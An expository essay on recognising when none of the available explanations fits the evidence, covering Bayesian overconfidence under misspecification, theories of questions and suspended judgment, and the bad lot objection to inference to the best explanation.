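# Recognising when no available explanation fits the evidence, and answering "it is unknown"

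## How comparing explanations can hide that all of them are wrong

People usually explain an observation by choosing from a short list. A doctor weighs a few diagnoses, or a statistician compares two models, and picks the one that best accounts for the observation. Some machines work the same way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics that held competing hypotheses in memory, picked experiments to discriminate among them and revised their probabilities as results came in. The explanations being compared form the candidate set, which may not include the true one. A method that only compares the explanations in this set will rank one of them best even when all of them are false. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have each studied how to notice when this has happened, and whether "it is unknown" is then the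 right answer.

### The food inspector

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) illustrate the difficulty in *New Theory about Old Evidence* by imagining a food safety inspector who visits a restaurant anonymously and orders five dishes. She tests each dish for a dangerous strain of *Salmonella*, using strips she assumes are perfectly reliable. She also assumes that a kitchen following the legal precautions infects 1% of its dishes, while a kitchen ignoring them infects 20%. All five dishes test positive.

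Her candidate set contains two hypotheses, "clean" and "careless". Each assigns a probability to every result she might see, and its likelihood is the probability it assigns to the result she did see. If dishes become infected independently, the likelihood of "clean" is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, and the likelihood of "careless" is 0.2⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 3,125).

To get from likelihoods to a verdict she also needs the prior of each hypothesis, which is its probability before the evidence. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

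P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E the evidence, P(H) the prior and P(E | H) the likelihood. The denominator, P(E), is the total probability of the evidence. The inspector calculates it by multiplying each prior on her list by the matching likelihood and adding the products. With a prior of one half for each kitchen, the sum is 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.5 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of it comes from "careless", so "careless" has a posterior of about 0.9999997 and "clean" about 0.0000003.

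The "careless" explanation fits the result badly, even though the case against the kitchen looks overwhelming. A kitchen that infects one dish in five would most probably have produced one positive strip (a 41% chance) or none (33%), and five out of five is the least likely count.

The inspector now considers that the strips themselves may have been contaminated, in which case they would turn positive whatever was on the plate. This third hypothesis has a likelihood of 1. If she starts again with a prior of one third for each hypothesis, "contaminated strips" gets a posterior of about 0.9997 and "careless" drops to about 0.0003. She has added a hypothesis without ordering any more food, and the same five strips that made carelessness almost certain now count heavily against it.

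Equal priors give the new hypothesis too much weight, since contaminated equipment is presumably rare. Suppose she gives it a prior of 1 in 1,000 and splits the rest evenly between the two kitchens. Its posterior is still 0.86. Contamination and carelessness become equally probable only when the prior for contamination falls to about 1 in 6,250, and each then has a posterior of about one half, far below 0.9999997.

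A prior of exactly zero is another matter. Bayes' rule multiplies, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there however many strips turn positive. As Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, that is in effect where the standard method puts any hypothesis that nobody has thought to list. (Their own remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, that every stated candidate is false and something else is true.)

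### Where the false certainty comes from

Dividing by the total probability of the listed hypotheses makes their posteriors add up to one, however badly they predicted the evidence. If we multiply both of the inspector's original likelihoods by 3,125, "careless" has a likelihood of 1, a perfect prediction, and "clean" has one of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The denominator grows by the same factor, so the posteriors don't change. The figure 0.9999997 alone therefore can't show whether "careless" predicted the result with certainty or gave it one chance in 3,125.

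Following the meal dish by dish shows how far the two can diverge. In the table, the priors start equal and every strip so far is assumed to be positive.

| Dishes tested | Likelihood of "careless" | Posterior of "careless", two candidates | Posterior of "careless", strips added as a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.952 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.9975 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.99988 | 0.008 |
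| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.999994 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |

With two explanations to compare, the inspector becomes more confident in carelessness with each strip, even though carelessness made each result improbable. Any exact run of results becomes less probable as it gets longer, even under a true hypothesis, so a shrinking likelihood does not by itself prove that an explanation is bad. A low likelihood has to be compared with some standard before it counts as a misfit.

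An explanation's relative fit is how well it accounts for the evidence compared with the other candidates, while its absolute fit is how well it does so by a standard that does not depend on them. "Careless" had excellent relative fit against "clean" but poor absolute fit. Priors and posteriors over a closed list reflect only relative fit.

The tutorial *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* contains an example in which the Bayes factor does not depend on how well either hypothesis fits the data in absolute terms. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses. In the example, one hypothesis puts the chance of success on each trial at exactly θ₀, and the other puts it somewhere below θ₀, with every value equally probable. If all *n* trials succeed, the probability of that run is θ₀ⁿ under the exact hypothesis and θ₀ⁿ/(n + 1) under its rival, averaged over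 the values below θ₀. The ratio is n + 1, whatever the value of θ₀. After 99 successes in a row, the Bayes factor therefore favours the exact hypothesis by 100 to 1, whether θ₀ is 0.99 and the run had a probability of about 0.37 under that hypothesis, or θ₀ is 0.01 and the probability was 10⁻¹⁹⁸.

*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* accepts this criticism in full but extends it to statistical modelling in general. That seems right, so the criticism is not a reason to give up Bayesian comparison in particular. The paper uses the example of Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that share a correlation of 0.816 and yield identical significance tests, confidence intervals and Bayes factors. Plots of the four sets quickly show that those numbers are meaningful for only one of them.

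### Why more evidence may not help

If the strips were indeed bad, the inspector's two-item list is an example of misspecification, which means that a statistical model, or a set of models, does not contain the process that produced the data. More data pushes the true model's posterior probability towards one when that model is on the list, but may not expose the problem when it is missing. Yang and Zhu (2018) worked out what happens in the second case in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*.

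Yang and Zhu's simplest case is a fair coin. One candidate explanation says the coin lands heads 40% of the time, the other says 60%, and the two have equal priors. Both are wrong, and they are equally wrong by the measure Yang and Zhu use, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. As the number of tosses grows, the method more often becomes nearly certain of one candidate or the other, although one would expect a sensible method to give each a probability near one half. At a thousand tosses, the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of data sets. At ten thousand tosses the share is 9%, and at a million it is below 1%.

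When a fair coin is tested against only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, one of them can look nearly certain even though both are wrong. If they start out equally likely, the odds for 60% over 40% are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails, so 12 more heads than tails is enough for about 130 to 1. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about 32. The typical difference keeps growing with the number of tosses, while the difference needed for near-certainty stays at 12, so chance determines which hypothesis is favoured. For example, 506 heads in 1,000 tosses gives the hypothesis that predicts 600 heads a posterior probability above 0.99.

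Yang and Zhu's coin example was motivated by a real problem, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. Biologists compute a posterior for each candidate tree from DNA sequences, using a model of how sequences change over time. The model is always a simplification, so every candidate explanation, which combines a tree with the model, is wrong in some respect, even when the tree is right. Posteriors of 100% are so common in this field that biologists customarily print the figure only when it is lower. Some of these certainties must be false, because different models of sequence change can yield conflicting trees from the same data. In one set of simulations, Yang and Zhu generated sequences from a known tree and analysed them with a slightly wrong model. At 10,000 sites per sequence, a wrong tree received a posterior above 99% in 16.6% of data sets. With enough data the true tree does get the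 highest posterior, but the method is overconfident long before it becomes reliable. Yang and Zhu conjecture that this explains the suspicious certainties in published trees, which is plausible. The main alternative explanation is that neighbouring sites are not independent and so carry less information than the method assumes. In that case posteriors should be more extreme in genes than in the DNA between them, but the evidence points the other way.

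Yang and Zhu state a defence of the method, which is that Bayes' rule worked as it should and the user made the error by leaving the true explanation off the list. This is mathematically correct, because the posterior gives the probability of each explanation on the assumption that one of those listed is true. The defence is less reassuring in practice, because people who read "0.9999997" tend to forget that assumption, and because a user who knew which explanation was missing would have included it.

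Another response is to interpret the probabilities more modestly, though this doesn't fully solve the problem. *Decision-making under model misspecification* notes, in a discussion of climate policy, that when the listed models do not exhaust the possibilities, a prior can no longer express the belief that a given model is correct. It could instead express the belief that the model is the best approximation available. The inspector's posterior would then mean only that "careless" is almost certainly closer to the truth than the other hypothesis. In the coin example, however, 40% and 60% are equally far from 50%, yet the method ends up giving one of them a probability close to 1. When Yang and Zhu replaced 40% with 42%, so that one candidate was closer, the more distant one still got a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets of a thousand tosses.

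Comparing explanations still has some value when the list is faulty. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021) took seven models of how neurons connect in a small module of the mouse brain and simulated a wiring diagram from each. For each target diagram, they generated many more diagrams from the candidate models, kept the ones that resembled the target, and counted which models these had come from. When all seven models were candidates, the posterior probability concentrated on the correct one. When they removed the correct model and repeated the comparison, the posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining six rather than spreading evenly across them.

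The favoured models tended to resemble the missing one, and almost all the models with a posterior of zero were among those least like it. Klinger and colleagues suggest that the rejections may therefore be trustworthy even when the winner is false. The test had only one run for each missing model, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the restaurant example, where five positive strips were a good reason to doubt that everything was in order but a poor reason to blame the cook. The shape of the posterior also doesn't reveal whether the right answer is on the list, because the posterior is concentrated when it is and often when it isn't.

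For this reason, the statisticians Gelman, Meng and Stern hold that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least check whether the model summarises the data reasonably well. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* treats overconfidence from a misspecified model as a particular danger where the conclusions affect public health, as in the approval of medicines, and recommends the same kind of check.

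This raises three questions. How can anyone detect that every explanation on a list is wrong when the right one isn't there to compare them with? What should we call that situation, given that "I don't know" also covers a tie between two good explanations? And should the person or machine choosing be allowed to answer "unknown", when some who could have picked the right explanation may choose that instead?

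## How "none of these" differs from uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim

People answer "it is unknown" in at least five different situations. Suppose two flatmates find a puddle on their kitchen floor and can't tell whether it came from the dishwasher or the fridge. The table gives five possible reasons.

| Why the answer is "unknown" | What has happened in the kitchen | What would help |
|---|---|---|
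| Too little evidence | The flatmates have only just noticed the puddle and have examined neither machine. | Looking under both |
| Evidence that does not separate the candidates | Both machines are damp underneath, and the puddle lies midway between them. | A test that would turn out differently for the two, such as leaving the dishwasher off for a few days |
| Evidence against every candidate | The floor under both machines is dry, and the puddle is at the far end of the room. | Another candidate, such as the pipe under the sink |
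| A false presupposition | There is no puddle. The shiny patch is fresh floor polish. | Dropping the question |
| Ignorance peculiar to the speaker | The flatmates were out, but a neighbour saw the dishwasher hose burst. | Asking the neighbour |

When the neighbour saw it happen, the flatmates should strictly answer "we don't know", because somebody does.

Too little evidence and evenly balanced evidence both call for the verdict "undecided", but they need different remedies. Flatmates who haven't looked can learn from almost anything they look at. Flatmates with two damp machines have already looked, and a second inspection of the damp would teach them nothing. If both machines are dry, the verdict is "none of these", and testing one machine against the other is a waste of time. (Designers of automatic classifiers draw much the same line, between ambiguity rejection and distance rejection.)

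### Claims, negations and lists

The negation of "the dishwasher leaked" is "the dishwasher did not leak". The negation is true if the fridge or a pipe leaked instead, or if there was never a puddle, so it covers every possibility that the original claim leaves out. In ordinary logic exactly one of the two is true, and their probabilities add up to one whatever the evidence. Someone who puts the claim at 50-50 doesn't know which is true but can be sure that one of them is.

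"The dishwasher leaked" and "the fridge leaked" are a different sort of pair. Each is a specific explanation for the water, and both can be false. Both can also be true, if the two machines failed on the same day. Some lists do cover every case, such as heads and tails for a coin lying flat on a table. But people usually list two explanations because those are the two they thought of, so they need a separate reason to believe the list is complete.

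The flatmates can also treat each item on their list as a separate yes-or-no claim, such as "the dishwasher leaked" or "the fridge leaked". If both machines are damp, they have middling confidence in each claim. If both are dry, they can consistently reject both claims, perhaps with great confidence. Someone who answers "none of these" therefore has low, not middling, confidence in every candidate, and often has no idea what happened instead.

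### The same 50-50 from opposite evidence

Probabilities can hide this difference. Let the dishwasher and the fridge start with equal priors, and suppose that each explanation gives the evidence a probability of 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives the dishwasher a posterior of

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

Now suppose that the evidence is so odd that each explanation gives it a probability of only one in a million:

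(0.5 × 0.000001) / (0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.5 × 0.000001) = 0.5

The flatmates get 50-50 both times. The division removes any sign of how well the explanations fit in absolute terms, as it did with the food inspector's two kitchens.

A further clue does not recover the difference between two reasonable explanations and two hopeless ones. If the fridge and dishwasher explanations are tied, and the flatmates find something four times as probable on the fridge explanation as on the dishwasher explanation, the fridge rises to 0.8 in both cases. That is progress if both explanations were reasonable, but if both were hopeless, the flatmates now favour a hopeless explanation, when the tie might have made them hesitate.

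The two cases lead to different conclusions once the flatmates consider a third explanation. Suppose that a leaking pipe has a prior of only 1 in 1,000 and a likelihood of 0.1, and that the two machines share the rest of the prior equally. The pipe's posterior is about 0.00025 if each machine has a likelihood of 0.4, but about 0.99 if each has a likelihood of one in a million.

This low likelihood is alarming because a leaking pipe would have made the evidence far less surprising, not simply because it is low. Someone who sees only the 50-50 would miss this problem.

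### What a question takes for granted

Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's 1976 theory of questions has useful terms for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives their definitions. A direct answer completely answers the question and does no more, but it need not be true. A question presupposes a statement if the statement must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. Denying a presupposition gives a corrective answer, which Belnap and Steel, like most later theorists, do not count as a direct answer.

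One of the encyclopedia's examples is "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", where a quorum is the minimum attendance that the rules require. The direct answers are that there was a quorum and that there was not. Both presuppose that a meeting occurred, so "the meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer. A yes-or-no question can therefore have a false presupposition.

Another example is "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" On one reading, this is a yes-or-no question about whether Jones lives in any of the three countries, and "no" is a direct answer. On the other, it asks which of the three Jones lives in, so it has three direct answers and presupposes that one of them is true. "In none of them" is then a corrective answer. In speech, intonation often shows which reading is meant. If the voice rises on "Ann" and falls on "Bill" in "Is Ann coming, or Bill?", the speaker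 wants to know which of the two is coming.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "neither" and "both" have a different status here from "Ann" and "Bill", and one well-known family of theories has trouble representing this difference. In these theories, a question divides all the possibilities into groups, one for each complete true answer. "Neither" gets a group like any other, and nothing marks it as an answer the question didn't offer. Similarly, a form with a box for every suspect and a box for "none of the above" makes "none" available, but also makes it look like one more suspect.

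These terms apply quite directly to explanations. In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer rather than a proposition or a list of propositions. It answers the question of why one thing happened in contrast to certain others. On this account, a why-question presupposes that the thing happened, that the others did not, and that some relevant fact accounts for the difference. If the background knowledge doesn't support the first two presuppositions, the question does not arise.

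The third can fail even when the question does arise. Suppose that ten people have untreated syphilis and only John develops paresis, one of its late complications. If chance alone determines which of them develop it, nothing explains why John did and the other nine did not, and van Fraassen would reject that question. The question of why John developed paresis when Bill and Sarah did not does have an answer, because John had syphilis and they never did. Answering "none of these" normally suggests that the true explanation is one nobody has listed, and the usual next step is to look for it, but no explanation of why John differed from the other nine would exist to be found.

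### Is it suspended judgment?

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, have traditionally recognised three attitudes to a claim: believing it, disbelieving it and suspending judgment. Answering "none of these" may just be a way of suspending judgment, in which case it hardly needs a separate name. Whether it is depends on what suspending judgment is, and philosophers disagree about that.

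Suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief, since a rock lacks beliefs but doesn't suspend judgment. According to Friedman's *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), it is a distinct attitude directed at a question. English grammar offers some support, since we can say that someone suspends judgment about whether it will rain or about who broke the vase, but not that someone suspends judgment "that it will rain".

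*Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude* (Friedman, 2024) gives another argument. The possible answers to a yes-or-no question are easy to list, but the possible answers to "What is the earth's core made of?" include every substance there is. Someone who has never heard of sulphur cannot consider the answer "sulphur" but can still suspend judgment about the question. It is therefore hard to see how suspending judgment could be an attitude to each possible answer.

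The argument is helpful for thinking about candidate sets, whether or not it succeeds as a theory of suspension. "What left the puddle?" is an open question with more possible answers than anyone could list. "The dishwasher or the fridge?" includes only two of them. The flatmates can rule out both machines and remain undecided about the open question, so "none of these" can be the correct answer to the second question while "I don't know" is the correct answer to the first.

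Friedman also argues that a person suspends judgment about a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. Inquiring, in her weak sense, requires only that the question is on the person's agenda and that they are alert to information that might settle it, even if they do nothing to answer it. One of her arguments uses the question "What colour was Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari?" Someone who realises that Jefferson had no Ferrari should stop inquiring into its colour, and it would be just as odd for them to keep suspending judgment about it. Friedman's explanation is that suspending judgment involves keeping a question open, and this one should be closed.

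Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, objects that this explanation proves too much, because curiosity and wondering also become inappropriate once the Ferrari is out of the picture. If that pattern showed that suspending judgment involves inquiring, it would also show that inquiring involves being curious, and anyone with one of these attitudes would have them all. Masny's counterexample is a mildly depressed detective with thirty years' service who investigates a bicycle theft conscientiously and wants to find the thief because that is the job, but isn't at all curious about who it was.

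Questions that nobody can answer raise a different problem for Friedman's definition. Ferrari and Incurvati (2021), in *The Varieties of Agnosticism*, describe agnostics who expect further inquiry to settle a question, others who don't know whether it will, and pessimists who are convinced that it won't. A pessimist about whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon may believe that there is a fact of the matter and still regard the inquiry as closed. Friedman's definition doesn't cover this person. She replies that a person may reasonably stay curious about how often Henry VIII ate custard in 1512 while knowing that no evidence will turn up. That seems true of some people, but it doesn't show that everyone who is undecided about the custard has to be curious about it.

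In *Being Neutral*, McGrath thinks that the word "suspension" conflates several things. Suspending judgment is putting it off, with the aim of judging later or under better conditions. Refraining is deliberately not judging, with or without such an aim. Agnosticism is having middling confidence. A patient with suspicious skin spots who will get a definitive test result in a few days has a reason to put off judgment, but the coming result is no reason to have middling confidence now. Conversely, suppose that the only surviving document about a political crime makes a leader's guilt 50% likely, and that an official is about to destroy it. Anyone who has read the document has good reason for middling confidence but no reason to put off judgment.

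McGrath also describes someone who, for fear of jumping to a conclusion before better evidence arrives, manages to lose all interest in the question. He thinks this person can still be suspending judgment. Friedman replies that a person with no interest has dropped the question and returned to a "null state", neither believing an answer nor suspending judgment. She concedes that intuition alone will not settle the case.

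This is partly a dispute about a word, but McGrath's distinction is worth keeping. "Undecided" describes how the evidence bears on the candidate explanations, and whether anyone intends to keep looking is a separate question. The flatmates may be evenly torn between two damp machines and mop the floor without trying to find out which one leaked.

None of this makes suspended judgment a good description of "none of these". Masny disputes what Friedman infers from the Ferrari example, but leaves open whether she is right that inquiring and suspending judgment become inappropriate together. Friedman's observation about the Ferrari is still plausible, because it would be strange to suspend judgment about which machine leaked after establishing that neither did.

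### Rosa's argument for a fourth attitude

Rosa (2025), in *Rejecting the Question*, concludes that the traditional three attitudes leave one out. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People take stances on questions as well as on claims. A person can have a stance on where a band is playing tonight, or on how bananas fly.
2. Someone who knows that bananas don't fly believes no direct answer to "How do bananas fly?" and is not torn between the answers either. This person rejects the question, and that is a stance on it.
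3. People can take the same stance on a yes-or-no question. Lewis Carroll never mentioned whether Alice, in *Alice in Wonderland*, likes porridge. A reader may conclude that there is no fact of the matter, and so treat "she does" and "she doesn't" as equally untrue.
4. In all these cases the person treats the question as having no true direct answer. A false presupposition is one ground for doing so, and the absence of any fact is another.
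5. Being on the fence is different. Someone on the fence about whether Arnold Schwarzenegger likes porridge thinks that either answer may be true. Someone who rejects the question about Alice rules both answers out.
6. Rejecting a yes-or-no question is therefore a fourth attitude, besides believing the claim, disbelieving it and being on the fence.

Rosa's most convincing point is the difference between being on the fence and rejecting the question. People express the two differently. Someone on the fence can sincerely ask the question, while someone who rejects it would object that it has no answer. Both "suspend judgment" in the literal sense of holding back from a verdict, but so does someone who finds a topic too unpleasant to think about and may have no view on it. Holding back therefore can't be what identifies the attitude.

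Rejecting a list of two suspects requires no unusual logic, but the claim about yes-or-no questions is more open to dispute. Many philosophers accept bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false. If they are right, it is either true or false that a man with thinning hair is bald, even if nobody can tell which. Rosa answers that his argument doesn't depend on whether bivalence is true, because people can hold an attitude whether or not it is correct, just as some people believe that the earth is flat. This is enough to show that the attitude exists, but he concedes in a note that it would be incoherent for anyone who accepts bivalence to reject a yes-or-no question. So it is still controversial whether rejecting such a question is ever right, at least when the two answers are a claim and its plain negation.

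### The butler, the gardener and the silver

"Did the butler or the gardener do it?" has the same two readings as the question about where Jones lives. If it means "Was it one of those two?", a detective who is convinced that the cook is guilty can answer "no", which is a direct answer and expresses ordinary disbelief. But if it means "Which of the two was it?", the detective has to answer "neither". That answer is corrective, and counts as rejecting the question in Rosa's sense.

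The detective believes the same things about the crime in both conversations, which suggests that rejecting a question is less of a separate state of mind than it first appears. Ferrari and Incurvati make a related observation about people who think a claim is neither true nor false. These people count as agnostic if the only answers allowed are "true" and "false". If "neither true nor false" is also allowed, the question is no longer a yes-or-no question, and they have answered it. Similarly, adding "neither" to a list of suspects creates a new question, which a detective who rejected the original one can answer directly.

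Rosa allows that rejecting a question may just be believing that it has no true direct answer. He compares rejection to disbelief, which many philosophers regard as simply belief in the negation, but which still deserves its own place among the options. This is a reasonable defence, because rejection can be a distinct response to a question even if it consists of familiar beliefs. A detective whose form lists only the butler and the gardener, for example, cannot record that neither did it.

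"Neither of them" also rejects less than some other corrective answers do. The detective can still ask "Who did it?" If the victim turns out to have died in an accidental fall, that question no longer applies. Both discoveries refute a presupposition, so they are alike in Belnap and Steel's terms, but in practice the detective needs to look for another suspect only after the first.

A yes-or-no question can also contain a false presupposition. Suppose someone asks "Has the gardener stopped stealing the silver?" about a gardener who never stole any. "Yes" is wrong, and "no" sounds like an accusation. A claim and its negation still leave no third possibility, but "no" can be read in two ways. It can mean "it is not the case that the gardener has stopped stealing", which is misleading but true of someone who never started, and which covers every case where "yes" is false. It can also mean that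 the gardener is still stealing. On that reading, "yes" and "no" are two specific stories, and both are false.

The quorum question works in the same way. "There was no quorum at the meeting" normally means that too few people attended, which leaves out the possibility that there was no meeting. Rosa is right that a person can sensibly reject some yes-or-no questions, and these examples support that claim better than Alice's porridge does because they don't require giving up bivalence. But they work because the "yes" and "no" on offer form a short list that omits a possibility.

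### Being unsure whether the list is wrong

"None of the listed explanations is true" is itself a yes-or-no claim, whose negation is "at least one of them is true". So we can be uncertain about it and give it a probability, as we can with any other.

Rosa leaves open what attitude to take when someone suspects, without being sure, that a question has no true direct answer. One possibility he mentions is a state between rejecting the question and some other attitude. A simpler approach is to ask first whether any explanation on the list is true and then, if one is, which. A person can be unsure about either question while having a firm view on the other, so there is no need for an attitude halfway between uncertainty and rejection.

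Suppose the evidence bears equally on the two machines and at most one of them leaked. If *n* is the probability that neither leaked, each machine has a probability of (1 − *n*)/2 of having leaked.

| Probability that neither leaked (*n*) | Probability of each machine | A fair report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 | It was almost certainly one of the two, but nothing shows which. |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | It may or may not have been one of the two, and if it was, nothing shows which. |
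| 0.98 | 0.01 | It was almost certainly neither. |

If the flatmates leave out *n* and divide by the total for the two machines, they get 50-50 in every row. They can't work out *n* by comparing the two machines, so they have to get it from somewhere else.

Leaving out "neither" causes a larger error when one candidate is ruled out. Suppose that "neither" has a probability *n* of 0.5 and each machine has a probability of 0.25. The flatmates then establish that the fridge didn't leak, a finding that was equally likely whether the dishwasher leaked or neither machine did. The probability of the dishwasher rises from 0.25 to 1/3, and that of "neither" rises from 0.5 to 2/3. If the list contained only the two machines, the same finding would raise the probability of the dishwasher to 1.

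A useful report therefore has to cover both questions. A plumber told "probably neither machine, though if it was one of them we can't tell which" would start with the pipes, while one told "one of the two, but we can't tell which" would start with the machines. "Unknown" is shorter than either answer but doesn't tell the plumber where to start. It also helps to add whether the flatmates have confirmed that there is any water, because "neither machine leaked" is equally true if the floor is only polished. How probable "neither" must be before they give it as their answer depends partly on how bad each mistake would be, but they can report the probability before they choose a threshold.

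## When the best available explanation should not be believed

The flatmates could not find out how probable "neither machine" was by comparing the dishwasher with the fridge. The same problem arises for a very common way of reasoning, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example in which Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and someone has just seen them jogging together. The best explanation you can think of is that they have made up, so you conclude that they have. The entry then adds that Tim and Harry used to be business partners and still have financial matters to discuss. Once you know that, reconciliation may no longer be the best explanation.

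In its simplest form, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

- E is a fact.
- Among the available, competing explanations of E, H is the best.
- Therefore, H is true.

"Best" usually means best overall on criteria such as simplicity, the range of facts explained and agreement with what people already know. Weakening the conclusion to "H is probably true" or "H is approximately true", as some philosophers do, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the second premise still compares H only with explanations that somebody has thought of.

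### The bad lot objection

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen objected that the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Inference to the best explanation chooses among the explanations that people have actually thought of.
2. Being the best of these supports belief in an explanation only if the true explanation is probably among them.
3. Comparing the explanations with one another does not show that the true one is probably among them.
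4. So being the best available explanation is not, by itself, enough to support belief.

The second premise is hard to deny, because H can't be more probable than the claim that H's list contains the truth. Defenders of the inference therefore usually look for another reason to think the truth is on the list.

Anyone who believes the best available explanation needs a reason to think that the truth is among the explanations considered. A critic such as van Fraassen only has to ask for that reason, and does not have to show that the truth is probably missing. The philosopher Stathis Psillos thought van Fraassen's argument did require showing this. *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven et al., 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, corrects that reading.

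Adding "none of these" to the list of explanations guarantees that the list contains something true, but it rarely helps, because "none of these" explains so little. If we ranked explanations by quality, almost any explanation would beat its own negation. Suppose you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. As Dellsén points out in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, "there was a burglary" explains all of this, while "there was no burglary" explains none of it.

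Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, suggested an indirect comparison. If a rival R beats H, then "not H" also beats H, because R entails "not H". But this can only rule out explanations that have already lost. A detective who finds a better suspect can dismiss the previous one, but has the same worry about the new one. To judge the winner, Lipton would have to compare a more detailed version of it with the winner's negation, which still explains nothing.

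### Theories that nobody had thought of

The objection matters in practice if scientists' lists often omit the truth, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that they have. He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had when a better explanation of the same evidence was possible but nobody had thought of it. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. If present-day scientists are in a similar position, some of their theories have unconceived rivals too.

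One of his cases is heredity, which Dellsén (2024) summarises in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different false theory of heredity. The chromosome theory of Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton is arguably better than all three, but nobody formulated it until the early twentieth century. Even biologists who ranked the three earlier theories accurately would have chosen a false one.

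The history of optics allows a closer test, because physicists recorded what they thought of their own list of explanations. Dellsén tells the story in *Explanatory Consolidation*. At the start of the nineteenth century, most physicists accepted Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Between 1815 and 1818, Augustin Fresnel proposed a new type of wave theory, which explained diffraction, the way light appears to bend around the edges of objects. It also implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of an opaque disc's shadow. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. The particle theory could not explain it.

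This fits Stanford's argument well, since physicists had accepted the particle theory while a better explanation of diffraction remained undiscovered. Some of them then declined to accept Fresnel's theory. David Brewster admitted it was better than the particle theory but would use it only as "a temporary auxiliary". He objected, for example, that it could not explain why nitric acid gas absorbs some wavelengths of light and not others. By the early 1840s almost all physicists accepted the core of the theory. Later in the century James Clerk Maxwell developed it into an electromagnetic theory, and twentieth-century physicists abandoned the ether, the medium in which Fresnel had thought the waves travelled. The best theory of 1820 therefore had an unconceived rival as well, although much of it survived. Brewster was right to doubt the theory as a whole, but he was too cautious about its core.

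Such cases show that the problem is real, but not how common it is. In all of them a later theory replaced the accepted one, and to estimate a rate we would also have to count the accepted theories that never met a better rival. Atomic theory is one that has lasted, and several philosophers regard Jean Perrin's tests of it, which used the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, as nearly conclusive evidence for atoms.

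### Requiring the explanation to be good enough

Lipton and Alan Musgrave proposed accepting the best available explanation only if it is also "good enough" or "satisfactory". This requirement blocks some bad inferences. Suppose you hear scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. You have considered only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank may be the best of them, but it would fail a minimum standard, so you would keep looking and might think of a mouse.

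Dellsén has three objections to treating "good enough" as a threshold of explanatory quality:

- **Nobody has a suitable scale.** Astronomers can see that a sun-centred model of the solar system is simpler than an earth-centred one. They can't say how simple either is on a scale that also covers the law of supply and demand, as a general threshold would require.
- **Scientists don't behave as if they used one.** Physicists had accepted the particle theory, so it must have passed their threshold. Fresnel's theory was better, so it must have passed too, and yet many of them held back.
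- **No height for the threshold works.** If only the best possible explanation can pass, comparing explanations is pointless. If lesser ones can pass, an explanation may do so while a better one remains undiscovered.

The optics objection is weaker if the threshold can move. Physicists might have decided in 1819 that they had set it too low, because a theory they now thought false had passed it. But their standard would then depend on how likely they thought another undiscovered rival was, so explanatory quality alone would no longer settle the matter. The last objection is harder to escape. A minimum standard can be a good reason to reject every explanation on a list, but an explanation that meets it may still be false. (The same is true of statistical tests of fit, which do provide an absolute scale for some explanations.)

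Other philosophers weaken the conclusion instead. Theo Kuipers would infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its available rivals, and Dellsén has argued that it is often reasonable to adopt it as a working hypothesis. Weakening the conclusion avoids the objection, but sometimes people need a stronger one. Dellsén's example is climate policy, which depends on the theory of human-caused warming being true or nearly so, not merely better than the available alternatives.

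### Relying on background knowledge

Psillos argues that scientists do have an advantage in finding the right explanation, because they start from established theories, which rule out many possible explanations before anyone compares the rest. Ladyman and colleagues reply that this begs the question. Philosophers who believe the established theories are roughly true usually defend that belief by inference to the best explanation, whose reliability is in dispute.

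Lipton tried to show that the objection is inconsistent. Van Fraassen grants, at least for the sake of argument, that scientists can rank explanations reliably. Lipton argued that they could not do so if their background theories were mostly false. Scientists arrived at those theories by thinking up and ranking explanations, so he concluded that if they are good at ranking explanations, they must also be good at thinking up true ones.

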